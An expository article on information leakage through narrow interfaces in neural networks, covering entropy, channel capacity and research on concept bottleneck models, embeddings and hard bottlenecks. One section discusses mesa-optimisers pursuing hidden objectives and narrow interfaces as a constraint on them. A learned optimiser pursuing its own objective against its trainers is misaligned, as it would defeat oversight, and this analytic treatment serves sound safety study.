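# Information Leakage Through Narrow Interfaces in Neural Networks

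## What a bottleneck is and how much information it can carry

Information leakage occurs when more information passes through part of a neural network than the labels on that part describe. (Data scientists also use the phrase for a separate problem, in which test answers get into training data.) A neural network is a long calculation with many numbers that are adjusted during training until the outputs score well on examples. Most networks pass thousands of unlabelled values from one stage to the next. Some designers deliberately narrow one stage, so that everything the later part of the network receives has to pass through a small set of values called an interface. The interface may be a list of named properties, a symbol from a fixed codebook, a vector of a few hundred numbers, or a sentence of English.

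A well-studied example is the concept bottleneck model. Given a photograph of a bird, it predicts concepts such as "black wings" and "medium sized", then computes the species from those predictions alone. A person can read the concepts to see what the answer is based on, and can overwrite them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes a radiologist who sets the concept "bone spurs" by hand, giving the model a hint that would be very hard to express by editing pixels. Both uses assume that the value for "bone spurs" holds information about bone spurs and little else. Whether it does depends on how much information the value can hold and what the model learns to store in it.

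### Few dimensions, few labels, few bits

People call an interface narrow for three different reasons. It may have few dimensions, such as ten numbers where the layer before it had ten thousand. It may have few labels, so that a person can list everything the values stand for. Or it may carry few bits, which means that the number of distinguishable messages is small. People easily confuse these senses because an interface can be narrow in all three. For example, a list of ten yes-or-no answers has ten dimensions, ten labels and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible messages.

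If the ten answers are replaced with ten probabilities, the dimensions and labels stay the same, but the number of possible messages grows enormously. For example, the value for "black wings" might be 0.9371. Rounded to the nearest whole number, it means yes, but the trailing digits can stand for anything the rest of the network can decode, such as the length of the beak or the colour of the sky behind the bird. A number with enough digits could hold a whole book. A small number of dimensions therefore doesn't limit how much information gets through. A short list of labels doesn't either, because a label is a person's description of a value and has no effect on the arithmetic. The information is limited only if the number of distinguishable messages is capped.

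Shannon made the same separation between meaning and quantity in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory. He called the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem" and treated each message as one choice from a set of possible messages, which was what mattered for designing a telegraph or telephone line. His measures apply unchanged to a labelled interface, and they do not depend on what the labels mean.

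### Counting information

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on, the entropy H is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A teletype that sends any of 32 symbols with equal probability produces 5 bits per symbol. Entropy is lower when the probabilities are unequal. A concept that is present in one photograph out of ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because guessing "absent" is right nine times out of ten.

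Information measured with natural logarithms is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Machine-learning papers switch freely between nats and bits. In *GILBO*, a paper on measuring image generators, Alemi and Fischer (2018) calculate the score of a generator that has memorised 50,000 training pictures of handwritten digits and assigned a separate region of its input space to each one. The score would be log 50,000, which is 10.8 nats or 15.6 bits. Sixteen yes-or-no values are therefore enough to identify any picture in that collection, provided the receiver has the collection stored.

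Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains in X once Y is known. If a concept is present in half of all pictures, the uncertainty about whether a picture contains it is 1 bit. A detector that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the concept is present, leaves a 10% chance of error, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits, while for a detector that is right half the time it is zero.

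Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between a channel's input and output, over every possible way of using the channel. It depends on the channel, not on the messages actually sent. A noiseless binary unit has a capacity of 1 bit per use. If such a unit perfectly tracks the concept it is labeled with, and that concept appears in one picture out of ten, the unit carries 0.47 bits and leaves about half its capacity unused. To use its full capacity, the unit would have to be on in half of all pictures, which would make it wrong about the concept in at least four pictures out of ten. A unit that is on in 15% of pictures, including all those that show the concept, carries 0.61 bits and is wrong in one picture out of twenty. Noise reduces capacity, so a binary unit that noise flips one time in ten has a capacity of 0.53 bits. Capacity also adds up over repeated use. Shannon noted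 that a teletype sending n symbols per second can carry 5n bits per second. Similarly, a ten-bit interface used a hundred times during a task can pass a thousand bits.

The data processing inequality is the reason to trust a bottleneck. It states that if Y depends on X only through Z, then I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), so no processing of Z can recover information about X that Z has lost. Suppose a second unit copies the output of the detector above and also makes an error one time in ten. The final value is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for the cases where two errors cancel), and its mutual information with the concept drops from 0.53 bits to 0.32. For a network with an interface in the middle, the inequality guarantees that the output holds no more information about the input than the interface let through, however large the part after the interface is.

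The guarantee holds only if there is no side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that some concept models also give the final stage an unconstrained vector computed from the raw input, so limiting the information in the concepts does not limit the information in the output. The inequality also limits only the amount of information, not its content. Identifying one of 200 classes takes log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits, so eight binary units whose labels mention wings and beaks could instead encode the class as a serial number.

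### Why a real-valued unit has no limit in theory

Most units in a neural network output real numbers and are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The capacity calculation fails for such units. Cvitkovic and Koliander (2019), in *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning*, state that if the input X is continuous and f is a non-constant continuous function, the mutual information between X and f(X) is infinite. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviews the proof that this holds for common activation functions (the functions applied to each unit's value), including the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

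Dividing the range of the output into bins shows why. If the outputs are spread evenly over 1,000 bins, knowing the bin gives about 10 bits of information. With a million bins, it gives about 20. Finer bins give more, and in exact arithmetic they can be made finer without limit because no noise blurs the later digits. If the input is a digital photograph, the information is limited by the photograph's entropy, but a limit equal to all the information in the photograph does not make the output a bottleneck.

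In practice, the computer's finite precision limits the refining. Alemi and Fischer compare two functions of a number drawn evenly from −1 to 1. The function that keeps only the sign passes exactly 1 bit, even though pinning down the number itself would take infinitely many yes-or-no questions. The function that stores the number in the ordinary 32-bit floating-point format passes 26 bits, which they checked numerically. A short calculation gives the same result. The format uses one bit for the sign, 23 for the fraction, and eight for the scale of the number. Half of all values lie between 0.5 and 1 in size, a quarter between 0.25 and 0.5, and so on. The scale is therefore very predictable and contributes only 2 bits on average, for a total of 1 + 23 + 2 = 26.

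That is the mutual information for evenly spread values. The capacity is higher, because a sender could choose values that make fuller use of the scale. The format has roughly 2³¹ distinct values between −1 and 1, so the capacity is about 31 bits. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, where there are about half as many values, so each can carry about 30 bits. If a model passes on ten concepts as probabilities, they can carry up to 300 bits, compared with 10 bits as yes-or-no values.

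A trained network surely sends less than 300 bits of usable information, though only measurement can show how much less. To use the last binary places, the receiving part would have to respond to differences of one part in several million, and small rounding errors elsewhere in the calculation would disturb those differences. Designers who want a definite ceiling have to impose one by rounding the values or adding noise to them. Cvitkovic and Koliander list these two methods as the usual ways to make the mutual information finite.

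### What counts as leakage

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) divide the information in an input into the labelled concepts and everything else, which they call nuisances. A concept bottleneck model is trained so that the whole interface, Z, has high mutual information with the target Y, and each unit Zⱼ has high mutual information with its own concept Cⱼ. Neither goal constrains I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information that the unit holds about the input X once the concept is known. Almudévar et al. observe that, in the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire input and still meet the concept goal perfectly. Any value of I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ) above zero is leakage in the broad sense of information in an interface beyond what its labels describe, a definition that also fits interfaces made of vectors or text.

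Other definitions count only extra information about a particular variable, such as another concept or the target. Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes inter-concept leakage, where a unit carries more information about another concept than its own true concept would, from task leakage, where it carries more information about the target. Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y), where Ĉᵢ is the unit's value and Cᵢ is the true label. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures how much soft concepts ĉ (passed on as real numbers) add to the prediction of the target when the hard, yes-or-no versions c are already known, which is H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c). If the value for "black wings" also encodes the make of the camera, that is leakage in the broad sense, but it is task leakage only if some species tend to be photographed with particular cameras.

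Suppose a model must distinguish zebras, tigers, horses and lions, all equally common, through a single unit labeled "stripes". The true concept only separates striped animals from unstriped ones, so it supplies 1 of the 2 bits the task needs. Now suppose the unit outputs 0.95 for zebras, 0.85 for tigers, 0.15 for horses and 0.05 for lions. With a threshold of 0.5, it detects stripes without error. But each animal has its own value, so the unit carries both bits about the target, and the leakage is 1 bit.

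### Why training produces it

End-to-end training computes how the final error would change with each adjustable number, both before and after the interface, then adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. If a slightly higher "stripes" output for zebras than for tigers helps the later part tell them apart, training widens that difference. The name "stripes" affects training only through a separate penalty for wrong concept predictions, which is easy to satisfy.

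In the invented case, leaking adds little to the concept penalty. Suppose the unit outputs almost exactly 1 for both striped animals and almost exactly 0 for the others. The concept penalty, in the standard form of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, is then close to zero. But the later part can only guess within each pair, so the task error cannot fall below log 2, or 0.69 nats. With outputs of 0.95, 0.85, 0.15 and 0.05, the concept penalty rises to an average of 0.11 nats, while the task error can approach zero. Leaking therefore gives a lower weighted total unless the designer gives the concept penalty more than about 6.5 times the weight of the task error. A heavier weight does not remove the incentive. With 0.999 for zebras and 0.99 for tigers (and the mirror images for horses and lions), the penalty is about 0.0055 nats, and leaking still lowers the total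 until the weight reaches roughly 125. Those two probabilities look nearly identical to a human reader, but their logits, the raw numbers from which the sigmoid produces probabilities, are 6.9 and 4.6, which are easy to distinguish in a network that passes on logits.

This process does not require intent, and no part of the network needs to represent the label or a reader whom the extra digits might mislead. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen et al., 2025) classifies leakage as a form of shortcut learning, the tendency of trained models to exploit any regularity that lowers the error, whether or not that regularity is wanted.

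If the labelled concepts already determined the target, extra information would not improve the answer, and the pressure described above would vanish. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this condition as I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0 and argues that real datasets rarely meet it. For example, a list of animal concepts that omits "scales" will fail on reptiles, however faithfully the model uses it. He concludes that some leakage is benign, and even necessary for a model to be accurate. Almudévar and colleagues regard leakage as a defect, because a person who overwrites a leaking unit changes more than the concept. Both sides accept that ordinary training leaves room for leakage, but they disagree about whether to remove it.

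### Hidden optimisation and the appeal of narrow interfaces

The same facts bear on a worry in AI safety research, that training may produce a network that pursues an objective of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is also a search, and if the network it finds runs a search of its own, that network is a mesa-optimiser, whose objective may differ from the one its makers trained it on. The term describes the algorithm the network implements, not a small agent inside it. Such an algorithm has to propose plans, predict their results and score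 them, and the parts that do this must exchange candidates and scores. If those parts sit in separate modules with only a narrow interface between them, a single search across the modules looks hard to sustain. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, lists bounds on the scope and quantity of information among the ways to constrain AI systems without understanding their internals. A LessWrong post, *Modularity and Assembly: AI Safety via Thinking Smaller*, draws a comparison with a CIA analyst who sees only what a given task requires. How well this protects depends on how many bits the interface passes and how many the search needs. Drexler also grants that some combinations of stable, task-focused components could behave in problematic and unexpected ways.

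## Soft concept bottlenecks that predict more than their concepts allow

The design behind the bird and bone-spur examples comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). It turns almost any image classifier into one that works through named concepts. The designer shrinks one layer to one unit per concept, then adds a training penalty for every unit that disagrees with its label. The finished model computes y = f(g(x)), where the network g turns the image x into k concept values and the network f computes the answer y from those values alone.

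Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. On 36,369 knee X-rays, the model graded arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. On 11,788 photographs of birds, it chose among 200 species using 112 yes-or-no attributes. The bird annotations were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were annotated with black wings, they labeled every crow as having black wings. All birds of one species therefore share the same concept labels, which affects how to read several results below.

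### Three ways to train the two networks

In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from images, f learns to predict the answer from the true labels, and f receives g's predictions only after training. Sequential training starts with the same g, but f then learns from g's predictions instead of the true labels. Joint training adjusts both networks at once to minimise the task error plus λ times the concept error. A very large λ gives the sequential model, and a λ near zero gives an ordinary network that ignores the concepts.

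In independent training, f never receives soft values, so it cannot learn to decode them. In sequential training, f can learn to use any extra information in g's outputs, but g is not trained to put any there. Only joint training sends the task error back through f into g. In their sequential and joint classifiers, Koh and colleagues also passed f logits instead of yes-or-no values, and logits can carry a lot of extra information.

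### Better species, nearly the same concepts

The independent model misidentified the bird species in 24.0% of test photographs and the sequential model in 24.3%. Joint training cut this to 19.9%, closing most of the gap to the 17.5% error of an ordinary network trained without concept labels. Concept error hardly changed, at 3.4% for the independent and sequential models and 3.1% for the joint model, or about 3.8 and 3.5 wrong attributes per photograph.

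Leakage would explain this pattern. Low concept error, which Koh and colleagues took as a sign that the units line up with the true concepts, does not rule it out, because the "stripes" unit in the four-animal example made no concept errors and still leaked. The training set-up also strongly favored leakage through g. For the birds, the researchers chose λ = 0.01, far below the weight of 6.5 at which the leaking code in the four-animal example stopped lowering the total loss.

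The bird result doesn't prove leakage, though. Concept error fell by 9% and species error by 17% in relative terms, so some of the gain may come from better concepts. Joint training could also have moved the remaining concept mistakes to attributes that matter little for telling species apart, and an average over 112 attributes would not show this. Passing logits is not enough to explain the gain, which must come from a change in g, because the sequential model also passes logits to an f trained on them and does no better than the independent model.

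In a further experiment, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own kind of background during training, and these assignments were reshuffled at test time. The ordinary network's error rose to 62.7%, while the joint and independent models both had an error of 48.2%. Even the jointly trained bottleneck kept out much of the misleading background, but its four-point lead over the independent model disappeared. That would make sense if part of the lead had come from unlabelled properties of the pictures, although the experiment does not show which ones.

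### One concept in place of ten

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used a more direct test. They trained models on the knee X-rays with a single concept in the bottleneck, repeating this for each of the ten concepts. They compared each model with an "oracle", a predictor that receives the true value of that concept. If a bottleneck carries only its concept, the model should do about as well as the oracle.

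For the tenth concept, the root mean square error (on the scale from 0 to 3) was 0.80 for the oracle, 0.79 for the independent model, 0.75 for the sequential model and 0.44 for the joint model. Whichever concept the researchers chose, the joint model's error stayed between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 it reached with all ten concepts.

This is unsurprising because the grade and the unit's output are both single numbers. One unit can encode an estimate of the grade while still tracking bone spurs closely enough to keep the concept penalty low. The penalty did not prevent this even with λ set to 1, a hundred times the value used for the bird data.

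Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a unit's value. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. This is weaker evidence of leakage, because the same thing happened in independently trained models, where g is not trained on the task, and because the researchers suspected that existing saliency methods may suit concept bottlenecks badly. They concluded that independent training might be the only version that works as intended, although by their own account sequential training doesn't reward g for learning about the target either.

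### Leakage with no incentive to leak

A month later, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that removing the incentive is not enough. In their extreme case, the task was to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They then removed every four and five from the data, so the right value for both concepts was always "no". Labels that never vary have zero entropy, so they could not help to distinguish odd digits from even ones.

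They trained g on these empty concepts, froze it, and trained f to predict odd or even from g's two probabilities. The predictions were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question requires at least 0.11 bits of information, all of it leakage.

This happens because a classifier's probability depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Two images can both clearly not be fours and still lie at different distances from it, so the probability reflects roughly where each image sits in the data. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "four" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component, the single direction along which the digit images vary most. Position along that direction is enough to predict whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

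With enough concepts, soft values can convey much of the information in an image even if the concepts are meaningless. In another test on digits, the researchers drew random planes through the space of pixel values and defined each concept as lying on one side of a plane. The soft value of one such concept predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 59% accuracy. Soft values for a hundred concepts raised accuracy to 92%, compared with 78% for yes-or-no labels from the same planes and 99% for a network that received the pixels.

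How much information leaks depends on details unrelated to the concepts, such as whether g's outputs pass through a sigmoid. On a small artificial dataset with three concepts, the true concept labels allowed 74.5% accuracy. A sequential model reached 95.9%, although its g predicted concepts correctly only 87% of the time. Passing g's outputs through a sigmoid lowered the model's accuracy to 89.5%. A developer who saw only the 95.9% might conclude that the three concepts explain the task well, when g had passed on a mildly distorted copy of the input.

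The X-ray results of Margeloiu and colleagues are consistent with these findings. Their sequential model beats the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, mostly by a small margin, as one would expect if soft values hold some extra information they were not trained to hold. This leakage is a by-product of sequential training, but joint training lets the optimiser increase it.

### When a concept is missing

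Training encourages leakage most when the concept list omits something the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues built a case in which the right answer is easy to work out. Each example has three independent hidden numbers, and the task is to say whether at least two of them are positive. The natural concepts are the three signs, but the researchers labelled only two of them and gave the bottleneck only two units.

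A predictor given only two true signs can be at most 75% accurate. Half of the time the two signs agree, which determines the answer, and the other half they disagree, so the answer depends on the missing third sign. A predictor given the two true signs reached that limit, while the joint model exceeded 90%. The AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, was 0.875 for the true signs and 0.999 for the joint model. Each of the joint model's two units still predicted its own sign almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. Each also predicted the missing sign with an AUC of about 0.75, where a unit with no information about that sign would score 0.5.

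An unlabelled spare unit, added to capture the missing concept, did not do so reliably. Across runs, its AUC for the missing sign averaged 0.4 with a spread of 0.4. (An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, only reversed, so the unit may have held the sign in some runs and not in others.) The two labelled units still predicted the missing sign with an AUC of about 0.69. Giving all three signs labels and units of their own reduced leakage in this example, but each unit still predicted the other two signs with an AUC of around 0.65.

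If f cannot exploit leaked information, the missing concept lowers accuracy instead. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, generated pictures of cartoon robots whose type depends on known body parts, including whether the feet are pointy or flat. In one version, the concept list named only the six specific foot shapes that occur in the training pictures. At test time, 40% of the robots had other feet, for which all six concepts are false. Even with f trained on true concept labels and every concept corrected by hand, the model was right on only 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92% of the rest. When the list included a concept for "pointy or flat", those figures were 91% and 93%.

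So a designer with an incomplete list has to choose between a model that leaks and one that makes more mistakes. For this reason, *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts task leakage as useful if the designer controls it well, but treats leakage between concepts as always undesirable. The toy example suggests that the two are hard to separate in practice, because the missing sign is both a concept and the extra information that the task needs.

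### Concept embeddings

Some designers accept the leak and give the concept layer more capacity. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) replaces each concept's single number with a vector, called an embedding. For every concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", along with a probability p that the concept is present. It passes on the mixture p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻. With vectors of 16 numbers, the 112 bird concepts would take 1,792 numbers.

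To correct a concept, a person sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one vector alone. The designers also make such corrections at random during training so that f learns to handle them. They argue that the design gives incomplete concept lists the capacity they lack without adding unlabelled units, since every vector belongs to a named concept. In their experiments, the models matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary networks and responded better to corrections than standard concept bottlenecks did. They conjectured that this was because embeddings preserve more information about the input.

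This design allows leakage because the label constrains only p, while c⁺ and c⁻ can hold anything about the image that helps with the task. Correcting a concept does not remove this extra information, because the selected vector also comes from the image. A person who sets "black wings" to "present" selects the vector for "present", including any other information the network encoded in it.

In the robot experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues trained a probe on the embeddings of robots with unfamiliar feet, and it recovered "pointy or flat" with 99% accuracy. Probes trained on familiar robots and tested on unfamiliar ones ranged from 30% to 90% across four runs. The embeddings contained the missing concept, but in a form that a predictor trained on familiar robots could not use reliably. Even with every listed concept corrected, the embedding model reached 87.6% overall, no better than the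 88% of an ordinary network.

### How much leaks, and where

Almudévar and colleagues compared these designs on MPI3D, a set of pictures that each show a single object, with seven factors varying between pictures. The task was to name the object's shape. Four other factors served as concepts: the object's colour, its size, the camera height and the background colour. The remaining two, horizontal and vertical position, had no labels. The researchers filtered the pictures so that the concepts and the horizontal position together determine the shape, but the concepts alone do not. Vertical position is irrelevant to the shape.

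Every concept model in the comparison predicted the four concepts with 100% accuracy. An ordinary concept bottleneck, which passes soft concept values to its label predictor, classified the shape correctly in 99.9% of pictures. Two variants that pass only yes-or-no values were correct in 24.2%. Since concept accuracy was the same in all of them, the 76-point gap must come from other information in the soft values.

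To measure that remainder, Almudévar and colleagues trained two classifiers to predict a nuisance such as horizontal position, one from the true concepts and the other from the true concepts plus the interface. They subtracted the second classifier's remaining uncertainty from the first's to estimate I(N;Z|C), the information about the nuisance N that the interface Z adds to the concepts C. Dividing this by the nuisance's total entropy H(N) gives the uncertainty reduction ratio. A ratio of 100% would mean that the concepts alone carry no information about the nuisance, but adding the interface determines it completely. The ratio can miss information that the classifiers don't learn to use.

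| Dataset and kind of nuisance | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck | Concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, task-related | 35.0% | 28.1% | 43.2% |
| MPI3D, task-unrelated | 11.3% | 7.4% | 15.5% |
| Shapes3D, task-related | 45.5% | 18.1% | 15.8% |
| Shapes3D, task-unrelated | 42.7% | 20.6% | 40.9% |
| CIFAR-10, task-related | 19.8% | 18.5% | 27.2% |
| Birds, task-related | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
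| Animals, task-related | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

(Shapes3D is another artificial set, of objects in a coloured room. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes.)

On MPI3D the concept bottleneck scored 28.1% for horizontal position, not far below a network with no concept labels at all. Any model that gets the shape right must score above zero here, because the filtering ties shape to horizontal position. Vertical position is a cleaner test, because nothing in training rewards a model for keeping it. The bottleneck still scored 7.4% for vertical position, and 20.6% for the equivalent nuisance variable on Shapes3D. As in the parity experiment, soft values carry information about the image that the task doesn't need.

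Concept embeddings had clearly higher leakage scores than ordinary concept bottlenecks in four of the seven rows, and in three of those four they also scored higher than networks without any concept labels. They scored slightly lower than ordinary bottlenecks on the task-related nuisances of Shapes3D, and the differences on the birds and animals are within the noise. Skirzyński and colleagues used another pair of leakage measures on the robots and found roughly twice as much leakage in embeddings as in a standard bottleneck, though in a single run.

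The last two rows of the table are the best evidence that leakage can be minor. The interface removed only 3.8% of the uncertainty about attributes left off the concept list on the birds, and 1.4% on the animals. Task accuracy also suggests that leakage was minor. On the birds, the two variants restricted to yes-or-no values scored 75.5% and 73.5%, against 77.6% for the ordinary bottleneck. On the animals, one of them did slightly better than the ordinary bottleneck. Both datasets consist of photographs of real animals, while the 76-point gap comes from a dataset that the researchers filtered to make the concepts inadequate.

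The ratio may be low partly because of how the measure works. An interface can leak only information that the concepts do not already determine. When all birds of a species share their labels, as in Koh and colleagues' version, a dozen groups of attributes may be enough to identify the species, which determines all the other attributes. Almost nothing about them is then left to leak, and an ordinary network with no bottleneck gets the same 3.8%. The calculation also leaves out properties that vary between photographs, such as the background or the bird's pose. The small loss of accuracy in the yes-or-no variants is therefore more convincing evidence than the ratio, since it shows that the concepts nearly suffice for the task and that leaking would gain little.

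### What happens when a person corrects a concept

A leak that raises accuracy can still make the concepts less useful to people who rely on them. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 363 people to sort emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones. When the model's answer was wrong, people who saw only that answer were right 55% of the time, while those who also saw the six concepts behind it were right 68% of the time. People who could edit the concepts mainly changed ones the model had detected wrongly. Bogani and colleagues had trained the two halves of their model independently, so f had learned only from the true concept values. With a leaking model, the concepts shown would be only part of the basis for the answer.

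Editing a concept can also make a correct answer wrong, even when the person enters a true value and the model already had the concept right. When f takes logits, a person can't enter "yes" as a probability of 1, because its logit is infinite. Koh and colleagues instead set the unit to the 95th percentile of its training values for "yes" and to the 5th for "no". Take the "stripes" unit that outputs 0.95 for zebras and 0.85 for tigers, and whose 95th percentile is 0.95. If the model is given an image of a tiger and a person confirms that it has stripes, the unit changes from 0.85 to 0.95 and the answer changes from "tiger" to "zebra".

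Koh and colleagues saw milder versions of this. Although correcting just two concepts on the knee X-rays cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, a joint model with a small λ of 0.01 got slightly worse when they replaced its concepts with the true ones. On the birds, corrections helped independent models more than sequential or joint ones. They attributed this partly to the crude percentile rule. A joint model that passed probabilities instead of logits did respond better to corrections, but its species error was 22.4% instead of 19.9%. Almudévar and colleagues likewise found that correcting several concepts in an ordinary bottleneck can raise its error. On the animals, where they had measured little leakage in any design, corrections worked about equally well in every design.

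Skirzyński and colleagues separated the value of a correction from the damage done by overwriting. They "corrected" each model with its own answers, rounded to yes or no, which changes no concept and removes only the extra information in the soft value. They applied this to models whose concept labels came from CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. With a concept list written by a language model, accuracy on robots where they intervened fell by 7.8 percentage points whether they used the model's own answers or the true values. A standard bottleneck with accurate labels and an f trained on true values lost nothing from its own answers and gained 25.4 points from the true ones. Embedding models with the same accurate labels lost 16.4 points from their own answers but gained 18.0 from the true ones, so a good correction could outweigh the damage.

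The procedure does not isolate leakage perfectly. In the CLIP-labelled models, overwriting pushes scores to the 5th or 95th percentile, and f may respond badly to several extreme scores at once even if the original scores carried no hidden information. On photographs of 25 bird species, a CLIP-labelled model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 44.5% when Skirzyński and colleagues set every concept to its true value, while the accuracy of a model trained on human annotations rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. These figures come from one run, and some of the drop may reflect differences in how CLIP and human annotators apply the same phrase. A developer who compared the two models by their accuracy before correction would have chosen the CLIP-labelled one, even though it was less accurate after correction.

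## Binary concepts and learned codebooks

Soft concept values leak information through their exact size, such as the difference between 0.95 and 0.85. Rounding every value to yes or no removes that difference and limits how much information the interface can pass. The 112 bird attributes then allow 2¹¹² patterns, so one pattern can carry at most 112 bits.

That is far below the roughly 3,360 bits that 112 probabilities could hold, but far above what the task needs. Naming one of 200 species takes 7.6 bits, and identifying one of the 11,788 photographs takes 13.5. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes, so at most 200 of the 2¹¹² possible patterns occur as labels, and the labels carry at most 7.6 bits. Any further information must come from differences between a network's predictions and the labels.

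### Hard and autoregressive concept bottlenecks

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied hard concept bottlenecks, in which the label predictor f accepts only yes-or-no concepts. They trained f and the concept predictor g separately on the true labels. To classify a photograph, their model draws 200 random sets of yes-or-no values according to g's probabilities, passes each set to f and averages f's predictions. If g gives "black wings" a probability of 0.7, about 140 of the 200 sets will have a yes for it.

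This averaging weakens the 112-bit limit. The limit holds for a single set, but the average over many sets varies with g's probabilities, so some soft information still affects the answer. Separate training stops f from learning to decode that information. In the simpler version that Almudévar and colleagues describe, the model rounds each probability at 0.5 and passes a single pattern, so the limit holds.

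Drawing each concept separately also produces impossible animals. If g gives fur and scales a probability of 0.5 each, a quarter of the sets will have both. Havasi and colleagues therefore built an autoregressive predictor, which draws the concepts in a fixed order and computes each probability from the image and the concepts already drawn. Once it has drawn "yes" for fur, the probability of scales can fall to almost zero. When a person corrects a concept, the model holds that value fixed, draws the rest, and gives more weight to sets in which the corrected value was likely, so correcting a late concept can change earlier ones.

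The table gives their results on the birds. The concept score is strict, because a photograph counts only if all 112 concepts are right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 1) | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Soft models could name many species despite poor concept scores without leaking, because two or three wrong attributes ruin the strict score but need not confuse species that differ in many. Havasi and colleagues are therefore too quick to treat this combination as proof of leakage. Their intervention test is better evidence of it. Sequential and joint soft models still misnamed birds after the researchers supplied the true value of every concept, so f had come to rely on the exact size of the values. The hard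 models' advantage over the independent soft model is hard to interpret, because the hard models trained for at least 150 passes through the data instead of 60 and had a more flexible f.

The two figures in the last row almost coincide, possibly because the labels come from a majority vote. If each species has its own pattern of labels, getting all 112 concepts right is equivalent to identifying the species. Some photographs don't show the belly, for example, but the labels include its colour. To get that concept right, a network has to recognise the species from other features and output the colour that goes with it. The autoregressive model may therefore work largely as a species classifier that outputs the species as a 112-bit code. Its "black belly" output would then mean "belongs to a species that usually has a black belly", even if every value matched its label.

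To handle incomplete concept lists, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unlabelled binary units, using 100 for the bird data. A small extra network predicts these units from the labelled concepts, so a user can also run the model without the extra information. Comparing the two modes gives an estimate of I(Y;C)/I(Y;C,X), the share of the available information about the answer that the concepts contain. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) criticizes side channels for sacrificing interpretability and the ability to correct the model. Havasi and colleagues found corrections about as effective as in a model with the full concept list, except with only one or two groups of concepts. But 100 binary units have far more capacity than is needed to identify the species, so the labelled concepts may explain only part of the answer.

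### Writing a message in yes-or-no values

Binary values can carry unlabelled information even when they are all correct. In the random-plane experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues, the true yes-or-no labels of two meaningless concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 65% accuracy. Five concepts gave 72%, and accuracy levelled off at 78% with fifty. It probably levelled off because the planes' weights were all positive. Every plane therefore mostly measured the total amount of ink, and a hundred thresholds on one quantity distinguish at most 101 levels, or 6.7 bits.

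*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* would count no leakage here, because its definition covers only the information that soft values add to hard ones. That definition is reasonable for true labels, whose side information comes from correlations in the data. But a network's hard predictions can differ from the true labels, and those errors can encode additional information.

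Suppose a bottleneck has three binary concepts that don't help distinguish zebras, tigers, horses and lions. The later part of the network checks whether the first and third values agree, and whether the second and third agree. Together, the checks have four possible outcomes, one for each animal. Changing the first value reverses the first check, changing the second reverses the second check, and changing the third reverses both. The earlier part can therefore signal any of the four animals by getting at most one concept wrong, whatever the true values are.

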